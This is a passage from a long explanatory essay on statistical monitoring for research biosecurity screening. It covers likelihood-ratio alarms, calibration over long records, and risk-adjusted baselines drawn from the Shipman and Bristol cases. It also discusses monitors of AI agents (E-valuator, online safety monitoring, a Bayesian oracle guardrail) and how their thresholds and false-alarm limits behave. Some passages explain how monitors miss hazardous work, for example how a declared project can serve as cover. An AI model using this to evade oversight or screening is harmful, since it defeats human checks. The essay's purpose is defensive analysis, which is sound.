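Researchers have recently tried these tests on AI systems, though on short tasks instead of long careers. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) monitors AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps, often using tools. After each step, a second model, the verifier, scores how likely the run is to succeed. Runs that will end in a correct answer correspond to legitimate work, so a false alarm means flagging a run that would have succeeded.

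E-valuator learns the likelihood ratio for a sequence of verifier scores from labelled examples, because the true ratio is unknown. For each step, it trains a simple classifier to predict success from the scores so far and converts the prediction into a likelihood ratio. Ville's threshold of 1/α is valid only if this ratio is exact, so Sadhuka and colleagues instead set the threshold from a separate batch of successful runs. They record each run's highest ratio and choose a threshold that, with high confidence, at most a fraction α of successful runs would exceed.

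They tested the method on six sets of mathematical and question-answering problems, with three agents. The table gives their results on HotpotQA, a question-answering set, with the limit on false alarms set at 40%.

| Rule | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Learned ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier score with a threshold set from successful runs | 12% | 36% |
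| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The variant of Ville's threshold exceeded the false-alarm limit on four of the six problem sets, though only barely on this one. Sadhuka and colleagues think errors in the learned ratios are the likely cause. Their own method stayed within the limit on all six. It also caught failing runs sooner than the alternatives on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. At a limit of 30%, it took 5.5 steps on average, while the alternatives took at least 6.8.

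They also explain why a screener can't get the same protection by putting a threshold on a well-calibrated probability. Suppose a verifier correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the remaining 1% a 50% chance. About half of all successful runs then come from the large group with the low score, so flagging every run with a chance of success below 1% flags about half of the successes.

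In a July 2026 workshop paper, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues asked whether such complex methods are necessary. Their simpler monitor raises an alarm the first time a verifier's safety score drops below a fixed threshold. They choose the threshold from labelled examples in one of two ways. The first keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over possible sets of examples, while the second does so with high probability for the particular set the developer has. The second guarantee is stronger, but they note that it requires a more conservative threshold and, typically, more labelled examples. As expected, the second method caught fewer failures than the first.

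They compared both with two forms of E-valuator on MATH problems and on two sets of harmful interactions with AI models. All the monitors kept false alarms within their limits except, again, a learned ratio with Ville's threshold, which exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on answers from one model, Mistral-7B. The simple monitors caught a competitive number of failures and raised alarms earlier. On the MATH problems, they flagged wrong answers about halfway through, while the E-valuator versions caught more but much later.

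The quality of the signal mattered more than the choice of test. With a verifier trained for the task, the monitors caught nearly all the harmful outputs in one set of harmful interactions. With a general-purpose safety classifier, they caught fewer than 80% in conversations where people tried to make a model misbehave.

Schirmer and colleagues name tolerances from 5% to 50%, far looser than a lifetime cap of 0.1%. According to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), earlier work on a monitor called PrefixGuard found that a score can rank runs well and still fail to give usable early alerts when the false-alarm rate has to be low.

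Record length is a more basic obstacle to using calibrated thresholds on researchers, because a threshold chosen from example records limits false alarms only for records like those examples, including in length. Suppose an institution sets a threshold on individual proposal scores so that 5% of honest one-year records cross it. If the years are independent, about 64% of honest researchers will cross it at least once in 20 years. Ville's cap on false alarms holds at any record length, but it requires the exact likelihood ratio, which the institution would have to estimate.

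The institution would need examples of complete careers to calibrate the test for them. Sadhuka and colleagues give the minimum number of legitimate records as log δ / log(1 − α), where α is the cap on false alarms and δ is the accepted chance that the calibration itself fails. For an α of 0.1% and a δ of 5%, that comes to 2,995 complete careers of researchers the institution knows to be honest. With fewer, their procedure sets the threshold at infinity and never raises an alarm.

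## Do harm probabilities stay calibrated over a long history?

A reviewer needs the posterior harm probability to judge how worried to be about a particular file, because a cap on false alarms doesn't provide that information. The probability has to be calibrated, so that one in ten of the researchers who receive 10% is running a hazardous programme. A 10% probability should also mean the same in year fifteen as in year one.

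### How a correct probability behaves

Suppose a researcher's record has brought the probability of a hazardous programme to 20%. With the signal rates of the running example, the chance that the next proposal draws a signal is

0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.6%.

A signal would raise the harm probability to 50%, and a quiet proposal would lower it to 19.5%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is

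0.016 × 50% + 0.984 × 19.5% = 20%,

which is where it started. Statisticians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. Every correctly computed posterior probability is one. If a reviewer could expect the probability to be higher next month, it would already be too low today.

That average covers both possibilities about the researcher. If the researcher is honest, the expected next value is 19.8%, and if the programme is hazardous, it is 20.7%. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that, in general, the expected posterior probability of the true hypothesis never falls below its current value. An honest researcher's harm probability should therefore fall on average, or stay level if the proposals carry no information.

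The odds are also right whenever the reviewer looks, even if the reviewer waits for a file to look bad before opening it. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018) give a short proof in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*. Suppose a group contains every record with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1,000 when the reviewer stops, whatever its length and the reason for stopping. Each record is 1,000 times as probable under a hazardous programme as under legitimate work, so the same is true of the group as a whole.

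Large errors are also rare. In 1963 the statistician D. Kerridge published a limit on how often Bayesian inference misleads, and *Derivation of Kerridge's law* (Fowlie, 2021) extends it to hypotheses that don't start out equally plausible. The limit is Ville's inequality restated for probabilities. In the running example, an honest researcher has at most a 1 in 9,999 chance of ever reaching a harm probability of 50%, and at most a 9 in 9,999 chance of ever reaching 10%. Among 10,000 researchers, an average of at most nine honest ones ever reach 10%. The one full-time hazardous researcher eventually reaches it too, so on average at least one in ten of the researchers who reach 10% is hazardous.

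All of this assumes that the screener's model is right. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), considers a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns the next day whether it fell. He proves that if these probabilities obey the laws of probability, the forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Dawid finds this troubling because no amount of evidence could persuade such a forecaster otherwise. Joseph Kadane points out in a published comment that obeying these laws guarantees little, since someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered day obeys them too.

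A harm score has the same limitation, since Bayes' rule can be applied correctly to wrong inputs. The cap on false alarms required only a correct description of legitimate work, but a calibrated probability also requires a correct description of hazardous work and the right base rate. If the harm probabilities assigned to honest researchers rise as their records grow, at least one of these inputs is wrong, or the screener is combining the evidence incorrectly.

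### A laboratory with the wrong baseline

Consider a legitimate laboratory that works on dangerous pathogens and draws signals on 3% of its proposals. The screener still assumes that honest work draws them on 1%. The laboratory's log score now changes on average per proposal by

0.03 × 1.386 − 0.97 × 0.0308 = +0.0117.

The log score rises as the researcher does more honest work. It crosses the alarm boundary of 6.91 after about 590 proposals, or roughly three years. After 1,000 proposals with the expected 30 signals, the log score is 11.7 and the harm probability is about 93%.

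The same happens to any laboratory above the break-even signal rate of about 2.2%, because Bayes' rule compares only the explanations the screener considers. If honest work drew signals 1% of the time, 30 or more signals in 1,000 proposals would occur in about one in five million records. Such an unlikely result is a reason to doubt the 1% figure, but the screener's only alternative explanation is a hazardous programme.

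Laboratories below the break-even point can also trigger alarms. At a signal rate of 2%, the score falls by an average of only 0.0024 per proposal, so it can easily rise by chance. Roughly 30% of laboratories with this signal rate would trigger an alarm within a 20-year career, compared with the intended 0.1%.

A screener could do better by allowing for variation in honest signal rates, but its probabilities would then be right only on average. Suppose 1 in 100 honest researchers has a signal rate of 3% and the rest have a rate of 1%, and the screener is given these proportions but not each researcher's group. The harm probability for a record with 30 signals in 1,000 proposals falls from 93% to 0.24%. That figure is correct across all researchers with such records. It is still about 100 times too high for a laboratory that a reviewer knows is doing pathogen work, if hazardous programmes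 are no more common there than elsewhere.

De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, show the same gap in simulations. They tested whether a fertiliser changes the height of wheat, using a standard Bayesian test that starts from a spread of possible effects. When they drew the true effect at random from that spread, the stated odds matched the observed frequencies. When they fixed the effect at one plausible value, the odds were somewhat off. The mismatch became much larger when they stopped each simulation as soon as the odds reached 10 to 1, and the stated odds were too high on average in the runs that stopped early. An alarm that goes off when a score first crosses a boundary is the same kind of stopping rule, and each laboratory's signal rate is fixed, like the effect in those simulations.

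### Counting the same evidence twice

The running example multiplies by 4 for each signal, which is correct only if each signal brings new information. Suppose a new researcher submits one worrying protocol, receives a request for corrections, and resubmits it until the screener has seen it five times. If every version draws a signal, the log score rises by

5 × 1.386 = 6.93,

which is enough to trigger the alarm without anything else on the record. The calculated harm probability is 9.3%. But once the first version has drawn a signal, near-identical copies will draw one too, whether the researcher is honest or not. Their likelihood ratio is 1, and the correct probability is still 0.04%.

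A researcher with a typical honest year on file would need eight submissions to trigger the alarm, so this error affects newcomers most. It can also hide a hazardous programme. If the screener treated two hundred copies of one harmless routine request as separate evidence, they would lower the log score by 6.2, though together they provide little more evidence than the first copy alone.

Double counting is harder to notice when the screener is a language model that receives both the researcher's history and last year's risk score. The score already reflects the history, so if the model treats the two as separate evidence, it counts every old signal again. For the record with 8 signals in 200 proposals, using the likelihood ratio of 178 twice raises the harm probability from 1.7% to 76%. A third yearly review with the same mistake would raise it further, even if the researcher had submitted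 nothing since.

### The wrong base rate

By contrast, if the screener sets the base rate of hazardous researchers ten times too high, the posterior odds are about ten times too high for records of any length. The table shows the harm probability for three records under different assumed base rates.

| Record | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 signals in 200 proposals | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 277,000 | 1 in 2.8 million |
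| 8 signals in 200 proposals | 15% | 1.7% | 0.18% |
| Any record at the alarm boundary (likelihood ratio 1,000) | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

In the last row, the same alarm could mean an even chance of a hazardous programme or a 1% chance, and the record can't show which. An institution that vets its users probably has a lower base rate than an open website, so the two should interpret the same likelihood ratio differently.

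But assuming a base rate ten times too high adds 2.3 to the log of the posterior odds only once. An honest researcher whose baseline is correct offsets that in about 139 proposals, or eight months. The pathogen laboratory's error, by contrast, adds 2.3 every 196 proposals for as long as the laboratory keeps working. If harm probabilities drift upwards as records get longer, the base rate is unlikely to be the cause, and an institution should first check its baselines and look for repeated evidence.

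### Do language models update like Bayesians?

The calculations so far assume software that multiplies likelihood ratios. An institution might instead give a language model the whole history and ask how likely the researcher is to be doing something harmful. The model's output would be a posterior probability only if it happened to combine the evidence in the history according to Bayes' rule.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran an early test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, using a version of the martingale property for predictions. Someone who has seen 50 flips of a possibly biased coin should give the same probability of heads for flip 51 as for flip 75, because they have learned nothing in between. Imagining the intervening flips should not change that probability on average. Falck and colleagues gave language models 50 flips, had them generate further flips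 many times over, and checked whether the average drifted.

Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian over 25 generated coin flips, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Deviations were more frequent over 100 flips. When the numbers were drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated even on short runs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated in an invented medical diagnosis task. Falck and colleagues mostly kept their runs short because even a rare failure becomes likely over many steps.

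These were small artificial tasks and the models are now old. A research record also differs from coin flips because the order of events can matter. Buying a gene and then a delivery system may mean something different from buying them in reverse, so a model can treat the two sequences differently without being wrong. But whether the researcher runs a hazardous programme is still a fixed fact, so the harm probability should not drift predictably.

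*Martingale Score* (2025) measures how well a model's existing belief predicts the direction of its next change of belief. A Bayesian's existing belief should not predict this at all. Across many models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, and with several reasoning methods, beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. A screener with this tendency could turn a mild initial suspicion of a virologist into a strong one without any new evidence.

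*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares models from five families and finds that larger and more capable ones update their beliefs more closely in line with Bayes' rule. It covers only models that had not had the further training that turns them into assistants. Falck and colleagues suggest that this training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 model on coin flips.

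Performance over long interactions is less encouraging. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares models' belief updates during games with those Bayes' rule requires. In early rounds, beliefs read from a model's internal activity followed the rule much better than its stated beliefs did, but this advantage faded as the games went on. The updates also became smaller. A screener that responds less and less to evidence could miss a researcher who turns to harmful work late, or fail to clear one whose first year of work looked harmful by chance.

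*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares models with an exact Bayesian calculation in two tasks where the model runs experiments to find an answer. The models' probabilities were far from the correct ones after only a few experiments, and relying on them reduced the final success rate by at least 30%. Letting models reason at length helped considerably in one task, where Gemma 4 31B updated mostly consistently for up to ten experiments. Stronger models gave mostly coherent probabilities within a single conversation, but models often contradicted themselves across separate conversations. This matters if an institution reviews a record once a year, because each review would probably be a new conversation.

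A model could pass every such test and still be badly calibrated. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) checks whether a model's successive predictions form a martingale over text the model itself generated, and it distinguishes this internal coherence from accuracy about the outside world. A perfectly coherent model would still flag the pathogen laboratory if it assigned honest laboratories a signal rate of 1% of proposals.

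### Finding a period when the monitor worked

None of these experiments had a model judge years of research proposals. The closest evidence on how a long history affects a model's accuracy is *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026), which tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B on 100-turn conversations. Each turn updated something like a budget or an inventory and asked a question with an exact answer. Each model went through 30 conversations with the full history in view. Their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20.

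Accuracy also collapsed in conversations where the questions stayed equally easy throughout, so harder questions did not cause the collapse. In a second version, software tracked the budget or inventory and gave the model a correct summary with each new question instead of the history. Average accuracy over the 100 turns was then 52 to 59 percentage points higher.

Şenol also tried to detect the decline with standard monitoring methods, which learn what normal performance looks like and raise an alarm when it changes. These methods need a reference period in which nothing is wrong, but the decline began at the first turn. In most set-ups, no alarm threshold on accuracy could keep false alarms to 5%, because the conversations meant to represent normal performance were themselves deteriorating. Signals that can be measured without knowing the correct answer did not solve the problem. For GPT-4o-mini,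 the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy collapsed, which would have made the model look increasingly steady to a reviewer.

An institution could make the same mistake if it used the first months of a language-model screener's output as its standard for normal, because a steady drift in the harm probabilities would then look like ordinary behaviour. Validating the screener on short records with known answers would be safer, with ordinary software keeping the running count of signals and the log score, much as Şenol's software kept the inventory. How much this would help is uncertain, because Şenol tested fairly small models on arithmetic and gave them perfect summaries. Even the hardest questions were too easy for a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, to allow the calibration the test required.

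### Checking calibration by record length

In principle, an institution can check calibration by grouping researchers by record length and stated harm probability, then comparing each group's average probability with the share who turn out to run hazardous programmes. Dawid's theorem applies to these groups because it covers any set of forecasts selected using only information available before the outcome, which includes record length. A correct score should therefore pass this check for records of 100 proposals and for records of 4,000. Xie adds that calibration may depend on the user population and the version of the model, which matters when several generations of screening software have marked the same record.

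Calibration is hard to check because there are so few cases. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, even 100,000 researchers include only about ten hazardous programmes. Suppose the institution's probabilities are twice as high as they should be, so that they add up to 20 expected cases. If those probabilities were correct, the chance of finding ten or fewer cases would be about 1%, so the institution would notice the error. But if it splits the researchers into four equal groups by record length, the probabilities add up to five cases in each group, while the actual average is 2.5. Even if five were the correct expectation, a group would have two or fewer cases about 12% of the time, so the institution could not tell whether long records were the problem.

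This also assumes that someone discovers every hazardous programme. Dawid's forecaster learns each day whether it rained, but an institution may never learn what a researcher intended. If it investigates only people with high scores, it will find hazardous programmes only among them, and it will count the ones it misses as legitimate.

Signals offer a more practical test, because the screener learns immediately whether each proposal drew one. The institution can compare the predicted and actual numbers of signals, separately for short and long records and for different kinds of laboratory. For 50 laboratories like the pathogen laboratory, it would predict 100 signals a year and see about 300. Dawid suggests a similar test for independence that looks only at cases following an earlier event, which would expose double counting. If signals are independent, proposals that come just after a signal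 should draw one no more often than other proposals do.

The martingale property gives another check that needs no confirmed cases. Averaged over all researchers, the harm probability should stay near the assumed base rate of 0.01% at every record length. Suppose 1 in 100 researchers works in a laboratory with a signal rate of 3%. After 1,000 proposals, their harm probabilities average about 62%. The average isn't higher because some of these laboratories have fewer signals than expected. These researchers alone raise the average for the whole institution to about 0.6%, or 60 times the base rate. If the model were correct, the chance of an average that high would be at most 1 in 60. The institution has to keep the last score of everyone who leaves or loses access, since dropping those scores could hide the drift.

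Since nearly all researchers are honest, these checks mainly test how well the scoring model describes legitimate work. They cannot show whether the base rate is right, and they show little about how often a hazardous programme would produce signals. An institution could plant invented hazardous records to see how the score changes, but the result would depend on how accurately the testers had imagined a real one.

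## Can the baseline be adjusted for what a researcher legitimately works on?

A pathogen laboratory that draws signals on 3% of its proposals looks suspicious to a screener who expects 1%. The obvious remedy is to expect 3% from that laboratory. Hospitals have long faced the same problem, because a surgeon who accepts the sickest patients will lose more patients than a colleague who turns them away. They use risk adjustment, which means estimating each patient's chance of dying in advance and scoring the surgeon only on how actual deaths differ from the number expected.

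### How risk adjustment works

Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, give a standard formula for surgery. Let *p* be the patient's expected probability of death, and let *R* be the factor by which poor performance would multiply the odds of death, usually 2. The surgeon's log score then changes by

log[R / (1 − p + Rp)] if the patient dies, or

log[1 / (1 − p + Rp)] if the patient survives.

These are log likelihood ratios, as in the running example, except that each patient has a separate baseline. For a patient with a 5% risk, doubling the odds of death raises the risk to 9.5%, so a death is 1.90 times as probable under poor performance as under normal performance and adds 0.644 to the score. A survival subtracts 0.049. For a patient with a 40% risk, a death adds only 0.357, while a survival subtracts 0.336.

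Patients' risk of complications or death from the same operation on the neck arteries ranged from 0.24% to 41% in Bavarian hospital data (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020, *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*).

Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients who each have a 40% risk of dying, and 40 of them die. The adjusted score is −5.9, which counts in the surgeon's favour. If the hospital had assumed a 5% risk for everyone, the same record would score +22.8, well above the alarm boundary of 6.91 in the running example.

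Adjustment can also expose people whom a crude count would miss. *Case-mix and the use of control charts in monitoring mortality rates* compares crude and adjusted charts of deaths after coronary bypass surgery at 27 New York hospitals over ten years. The crude charts gave 14 signals of unusual mortality and the adjusted charts gave 16. Only about ten signals appeared on both, so about six appeared only after adjustment.

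### Bristol and Shipman

Two British scandals led statisticians to try these methods on long medical records. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients over more than two decades.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a risk-adjusted version of Wald's test to three sets of old records: Shipman's patients aged 65 and over (1979 to 1997), children under one who had heart surgery in Bristol (1984 to 1995), and adult patients of a team of heart surgeons in London. The test could have raised an alarm in Bristol after a national register of heart surgery was published in 1991. The London surgeons showed no significant departure from expected performance.

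For Shipman, the alarm would have come in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the baseline the statisticians compared him with. The later date is only about a year before his arrest in 1998. Spiegelhalter (2024), in *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter*, puts the 1985 alarm after about 40 deaths and says that it might have saved over 200 later victims.

Comparison with a good peer group can be very accurate. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes a review in which Richard Baker compared the death certificates Shipman signed with those signed by other local doctors. Baker estimated 224 excess deaths among patients aged 65 or over, and the public inquiry later confirmed almost exactly that number of victims in the same age group.

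All these analyses were retrospective, and the statisticians already knew which doctor to examine. A monitor would have had to find him among thousands of others.

### The other doctors who signalled

The Shipman inquiry commissioned a team at Imperial College London to find out whether routine monitoring was feasible. In *Following Shipman*, Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003) studied annual deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities between 1993 and 1999. They used CUSUM charts, with a minimum below which the score could not fall, and set the alarm to detect a rise in mortality of two standard deviations (a measure of how widely doctors' figures normally spread). At that setting, they estimated a 97% chance of detection and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

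The charts flagged 33 doctors, including Shipman. With the alarm set for a rise of four standard deviations, they still flagged Shipman and 11 others. If the rest of England and Wales had been similar, the stricter setting would have flagged nearly 300 other doctors among the roughly 27,000 then in practice.

Five of the 11 doctors worked in West Sussex. In *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates*, Billett, Kendall and Old (2005) adjusted for age and sex more finely than the Imperial team could, and found that these doctors' patients still died at 1.45 to 2.39 times the county's average rate. But more than a third of those deaths were in nursing homes, compared with 22% across the county, and the doctors with the largest shares of nursing-home deaths also tended to have the highest mortality. The most likely explanation for the high mortality was that these doctors had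 registered unusually many nursing-home residents.

Two experienced doctors then read the notes of 153 dead patients and found no evidence of poor practice. For 39 deaths, neither doctor felt able to certify the stated cause, and these cases at first seemed to differ from the others in worrying ways. Billett and colleagues concluded that the notes contained too little information. A reviewer of research records could likewise become suspicious of a laboratory only because it documents its work badly.

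*An investigation into general practitioners associated with high patient mortality*, by Mohammed, Rathbone and colleagues, examined two flagged doctors in the West Midlands. Discussions with the doctors also pointed to deaths in nursing homes. The monitors had not adjusted for these deaths because the patient database could not show how many nursing-home residents each doctor had.

### When honest people differ by more than chance

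According to Spiegelhalter and Best, death rates among the 1,009 doctors varied more than 30-fold even after adjustment for patients' ages. Statisticians use the term overdispersion for variation beyond what chance would produce. An alarm limit that allows only for chance will flag honest people whose work differs from the average in ways the baseline doesn't capture.

The problem gets worse as records grow, because luck tends to even out over a career while real differences persist. Suppose honest laboratories' signal rates follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for rates, with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of half a percentage point. A screener flags any laboratory whose signal count is more than three standard deviations above average, using a standard deviation that accounts only for chance.

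| Proposals in the record | Honest laboratories flagged if all have a 1% rate | Honest laboratories flagged if rates vary |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 7% |
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 17% |

After 4,000 proposals, the limit is 59 signals. A laboratory whose honest work draws signals at a rate of 1.5% will average 60, so it has about an even chance of exceeding the limit.

Aylin and colleagues widened their limits to allow for unmeasured differences between doctors' patients. Doing the same here raises the limit from 59 signals to 103 after 4,000 proposals. But the wider limit can also miss hazardous work. A researcher whose legitimate proposals produce signals 1% of the time, but who spent five of twenty years on a hazardous programme, would have about 70 signals, which is above the original limit but well below the wider one.

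Shipman benefited from the same kind of variation. According to Plus's *Could maths have caught Shipman*, about ten more of his patients died each year than expected in the early 1990s, but he was only 1.7 standard deviations above the average. By 1998, with nearly 40 excess deaths, he was 6.6 standard deviations above it. Spiegelhalter (2025), in *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter*, calls Bristol a clear outlier, with "clear water" between it and other centres. Shipman's death rate was extreme, but some other family doctors had even higher ones.

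It is better to account for a difference in the baseline than to widen the limits to tolerate it. If the monitors had known which patients lived in nursing homes, they could have raised the number of deaths they expected among the 11 other doctors' patients. The expected number for Shipman would probably have changed much less, since so many of his victims died at home, and he would have been easier to pick out.

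### What happened after hospital alerts

English hospitals provide a larger test. From 2007, the Imperial team issued monthly mortality alerts to about 135 hospital trusts, which each run one or more hospitals. The team monitored 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures separately at each trust. It calculated each patient's expected risk from age, sex, diagnosis, other illnesses, local deprivation, previous emergency admissions and whether the current admission was an emergency.

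The team set each threshold so that a trust performing as expected would have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in any one group in a year. But with so many charts, that still allows

135 × 122 × 0.001 = 16.5

false alarms a year. The team generated 255 alerts between January 2011 and November 2013. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, estimate that chance alone may have caused up to 49 of them, or 19%. Any differences between patients that the risk model missed would have caused further false alarms.

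The team sent 203 of the alerts, withholding repeats and those based on very few expected deaths. Cecil and colleagues followed 172. Mortality relative to expectation rose by about 5% a month in the year before an alert, fell by 61% over the nine months after it, and reached the expected level within 18 months.

Much of the fall in deaths came too early for the alerts to have caused it. Deaths were about 90% above expectation in the three months up to an alert and about 29% above in the next three months, but hospitals usually waited about three months for the letter. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves. Cecil and colleagues also point to regression to the mean, in which a figure picked out for being extreme tends to be less extreme the next time. An institution that reviews researchers after a burst of signals should expect many of those researchers to improve even if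 the review has no effect.

The alerts had at least one important success, helping to trigger the first investigation into severe failings at Stafford Hospital. But as of January 2024, Spiegelhalter understood that the Imperial system had closed and that a similar one at England's care regulator had not resumed after the pandemic. A network of children's intensive care units was still using the risk-adjusted version of Wald's test.

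### Setting baselines for research

An institution could use the surgical formula for research by replacing the patient's risk of death with the probability that an honest proposal of a given kind draws a signal. In the running example, a hazardous programme raises that probability from 1% to 4%, which multiplies the odds of a signal by 4.125. If the pathogen laboratory has a baseline of 3% and the same multiplier applies, a signal adds 1.33 to its score and a quiet proposal subtracts 0.090. A record with 30 signals in 1,000 proposals then scores −47, compared with +11.7 before the adjustment.

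The simplest baseline is the average for a researcher's field. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach to monitoring 45 surgeons in Lyon, building separate risk models for seven specialties in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*. But "virology" covers both people who grow dangerous viruses and people who only analyse their genomes on a computer, so a field average would still treat some of them unfairly.

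A baseline fits a researcher more closely when it is based on their declared project. An influenza vaccine project, for example, should produce many influenza-like sequences and few matches to plant toxins. The institution could instead compare each researcher with peers who use similar organisms, methods and equipment, which would account for some differences that nobody thought to declare.

Whichever it chooses, it should leave the researcher's own signals out of the baseline. Otherwise someone who has run a hazardous programme from the start will help define what is normal. Cordier and colleagues estimated their baselines from other operations by the same 45 surgeons, so a surgeon who had always performed badly would have raised the expected risk, though only a little because there were about six surgeons per specialty. In a field with two laboratories, the effect could be large.

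### Small and new fields

An unusual field may have very little data for a baseline. If the only other laboratory in a field has drawn 2 signals in 200 proposals, a 95% confidence interval for the honest rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. That range includes the break-even rate of 2.2%, so the screener can't tell whether ordinary work in this field would look suspicious.

Hospital monitoring has the same problem. Hubig and colleagues simulated charts for small hospitals with seven relevant patients a year. In one case, their procedure set the alarm limit at zero, so every chart raised an alarm whether or not care had deteriorated. In another, about 15% of charts raised a false alarm, though the intended maximum was 5%. Most of the small-hospital charts also missed real deteriorations within the year.

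New baselines have a similar weakness. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* reports that risk models based on the first two months of data were unstable and badly calibrated, though they became more stable as more data arrived.

One reply is to borrow information from larger groups. Spiegelhalter describes how a British programme that monitors deaths of newborns pulls each unit's rate towards the average of its group. For research, suppose that honest rates vary between fields as they did between laboratories in the table above. That prior knowledge is worth as much as 4 signals in 400 proposals. If a new field then produces 6 signals in its first 100 proposals, its estimated rate is

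(4 + 6) / (400 + 100) = 2%,

compared with a crude rate of 6%. The estimate moves towards the field's own figure as proposals accumulate. Until then, the institution should treat a high score in that field as weak evidence, because a genuinely unusual field will look suspicious at first.

### False purposes and dangerous fields

A higher baseline can also protect a malicious researcher. How much depends on how often a hazardous programme would draw signals in that field. If a hazardous programme multiplied the odds of a signal by the same factor as in other fields, its signal rate in the pathogen laboratory would be about 11%, and the test would need only 98 proposals on average to reach the alarm boundary. But if a hazardous programme drew signals at 4% in every field, its rate would be barely above the 3% for honest work in the laboratory. Even a test designed to detect exactly that difference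 would need about 4,400 proposals, or 22 years.

Adjusting the baseline for declared work gives a malicious researcher a reason to falsely declare a pathogen project. One defence is to have the researcher's home institution verify the declaration, as in the scheme of Feldman and colleagues. The screener can also discount only the signals that the declared project explains.

Suppose an honest influenza laboratory draws influenza signals on 2.9% of proposals and other signals on 0.1%. Someone who uses an influenza project as cover draws the same 2.9% for influenza but 1.1% for other hazards. The totals are still 3% for the honest laboratory and 4% for the other, but each non-influenza signal now multiplies the odds by 11. Detection takes about 420 proposals on average, or just over two years instead of 22 years. Adjusting the baseline this way doesn't help against a real influenza researcher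 whose hazardous programme also uses influenza, because the signals would be of the expected kind.

A deeper objection is that common behaviour need not be safe. Billett and colleagues were uneasy about using nursing homes to explain high mortality among their doctors' patients, because care in such homes can itself be poor. They had no independent figure for how many deaths would have occurred under good care. Likewise, if every laboratory in a field stores dangerous samples carelessly, each will look normal against a peer baseline.

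The baseline should adjust only how strongly signals count as evidence of a hazardous programme. When honest researchers in a field often produce the same signals, those signals are weaker evidence of such a programme, but an accident is no less likely. An institution should therefore not adjust its estimate of expected harm for what is usual in the field, and it should set standards for storage and containment independently of what most laboratories do.

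### Deaths and signals

The medical comparison is weakest in how it measures outcomes, because research has no equivalent of a patient's death. Hospitals usually learn within weeks whether a surgical patient survived, but a signal in a researcher's record is only the screener's judgment. If new screening software flags twice as many sequences, every researcher's signal rate may double even though the danger hasn't changed. The institution would then have to re-estimate every baseline.

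Excess deaths also deserve attention even if nobody intended harm, because they may reveal a bad procedure, whereas excess signals may show only that the software handles one kind of protein badly. Investigating an alarm is therefore even more important when it concerns a researcher than when it concerns a doctor. Edile Murdoch, a doctor who gave evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry into the deaths of babies at an English hospital, said that a signal alone would not have shown that Shipman was a murderer. Investigators would have had to look for another explanation and fail to find one.

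The medical statisticians could test their charts on Shipman's record because a public inquiry had established whom he killed and when. There is no comparable set of long records from confirmed hazardous research programmes.

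## Can a cautious Bayesian guardrail ever clear a long-running project?

Without long records from confirmed hazardous programmes, any description of one is partly a guess. The running example uses a single guess, that a hazardous programme draws signals on 4% of its proposals. A more cautious screener could keep many guesses and act on the worst one still plausible given the evidence. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose such a guardrail for AI systems in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Their "oracle" is an AI that only makes predictions. When an agent, such as another AI system, proposes an action, the oracle estimates the probability that it would cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if that probability is too high.

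### Acting on the worst plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues compare the oracle to a committee of wise people with different theories of the world, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the majority can outvote the member who is right. If it uses the highest estimate, it can never underestimate the true risk, but a single far-fetched theory can block any action. The guardrail therefore uses the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible, given their prior probabilities and the data so far.

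This only works if misleading evidence rarely makes the true theory look implausible. Bengio and colleagues prove that, for any *d* between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − *d*,

P(true theory | record) ≥ *d* × P(true theory)

at every point in the record, however long it gets. For example, if the true theory has a prior of 1 in 10,000 and *d* is 10%, there is at least a 90% chance that its posterior never falls below 1 in 100,000.

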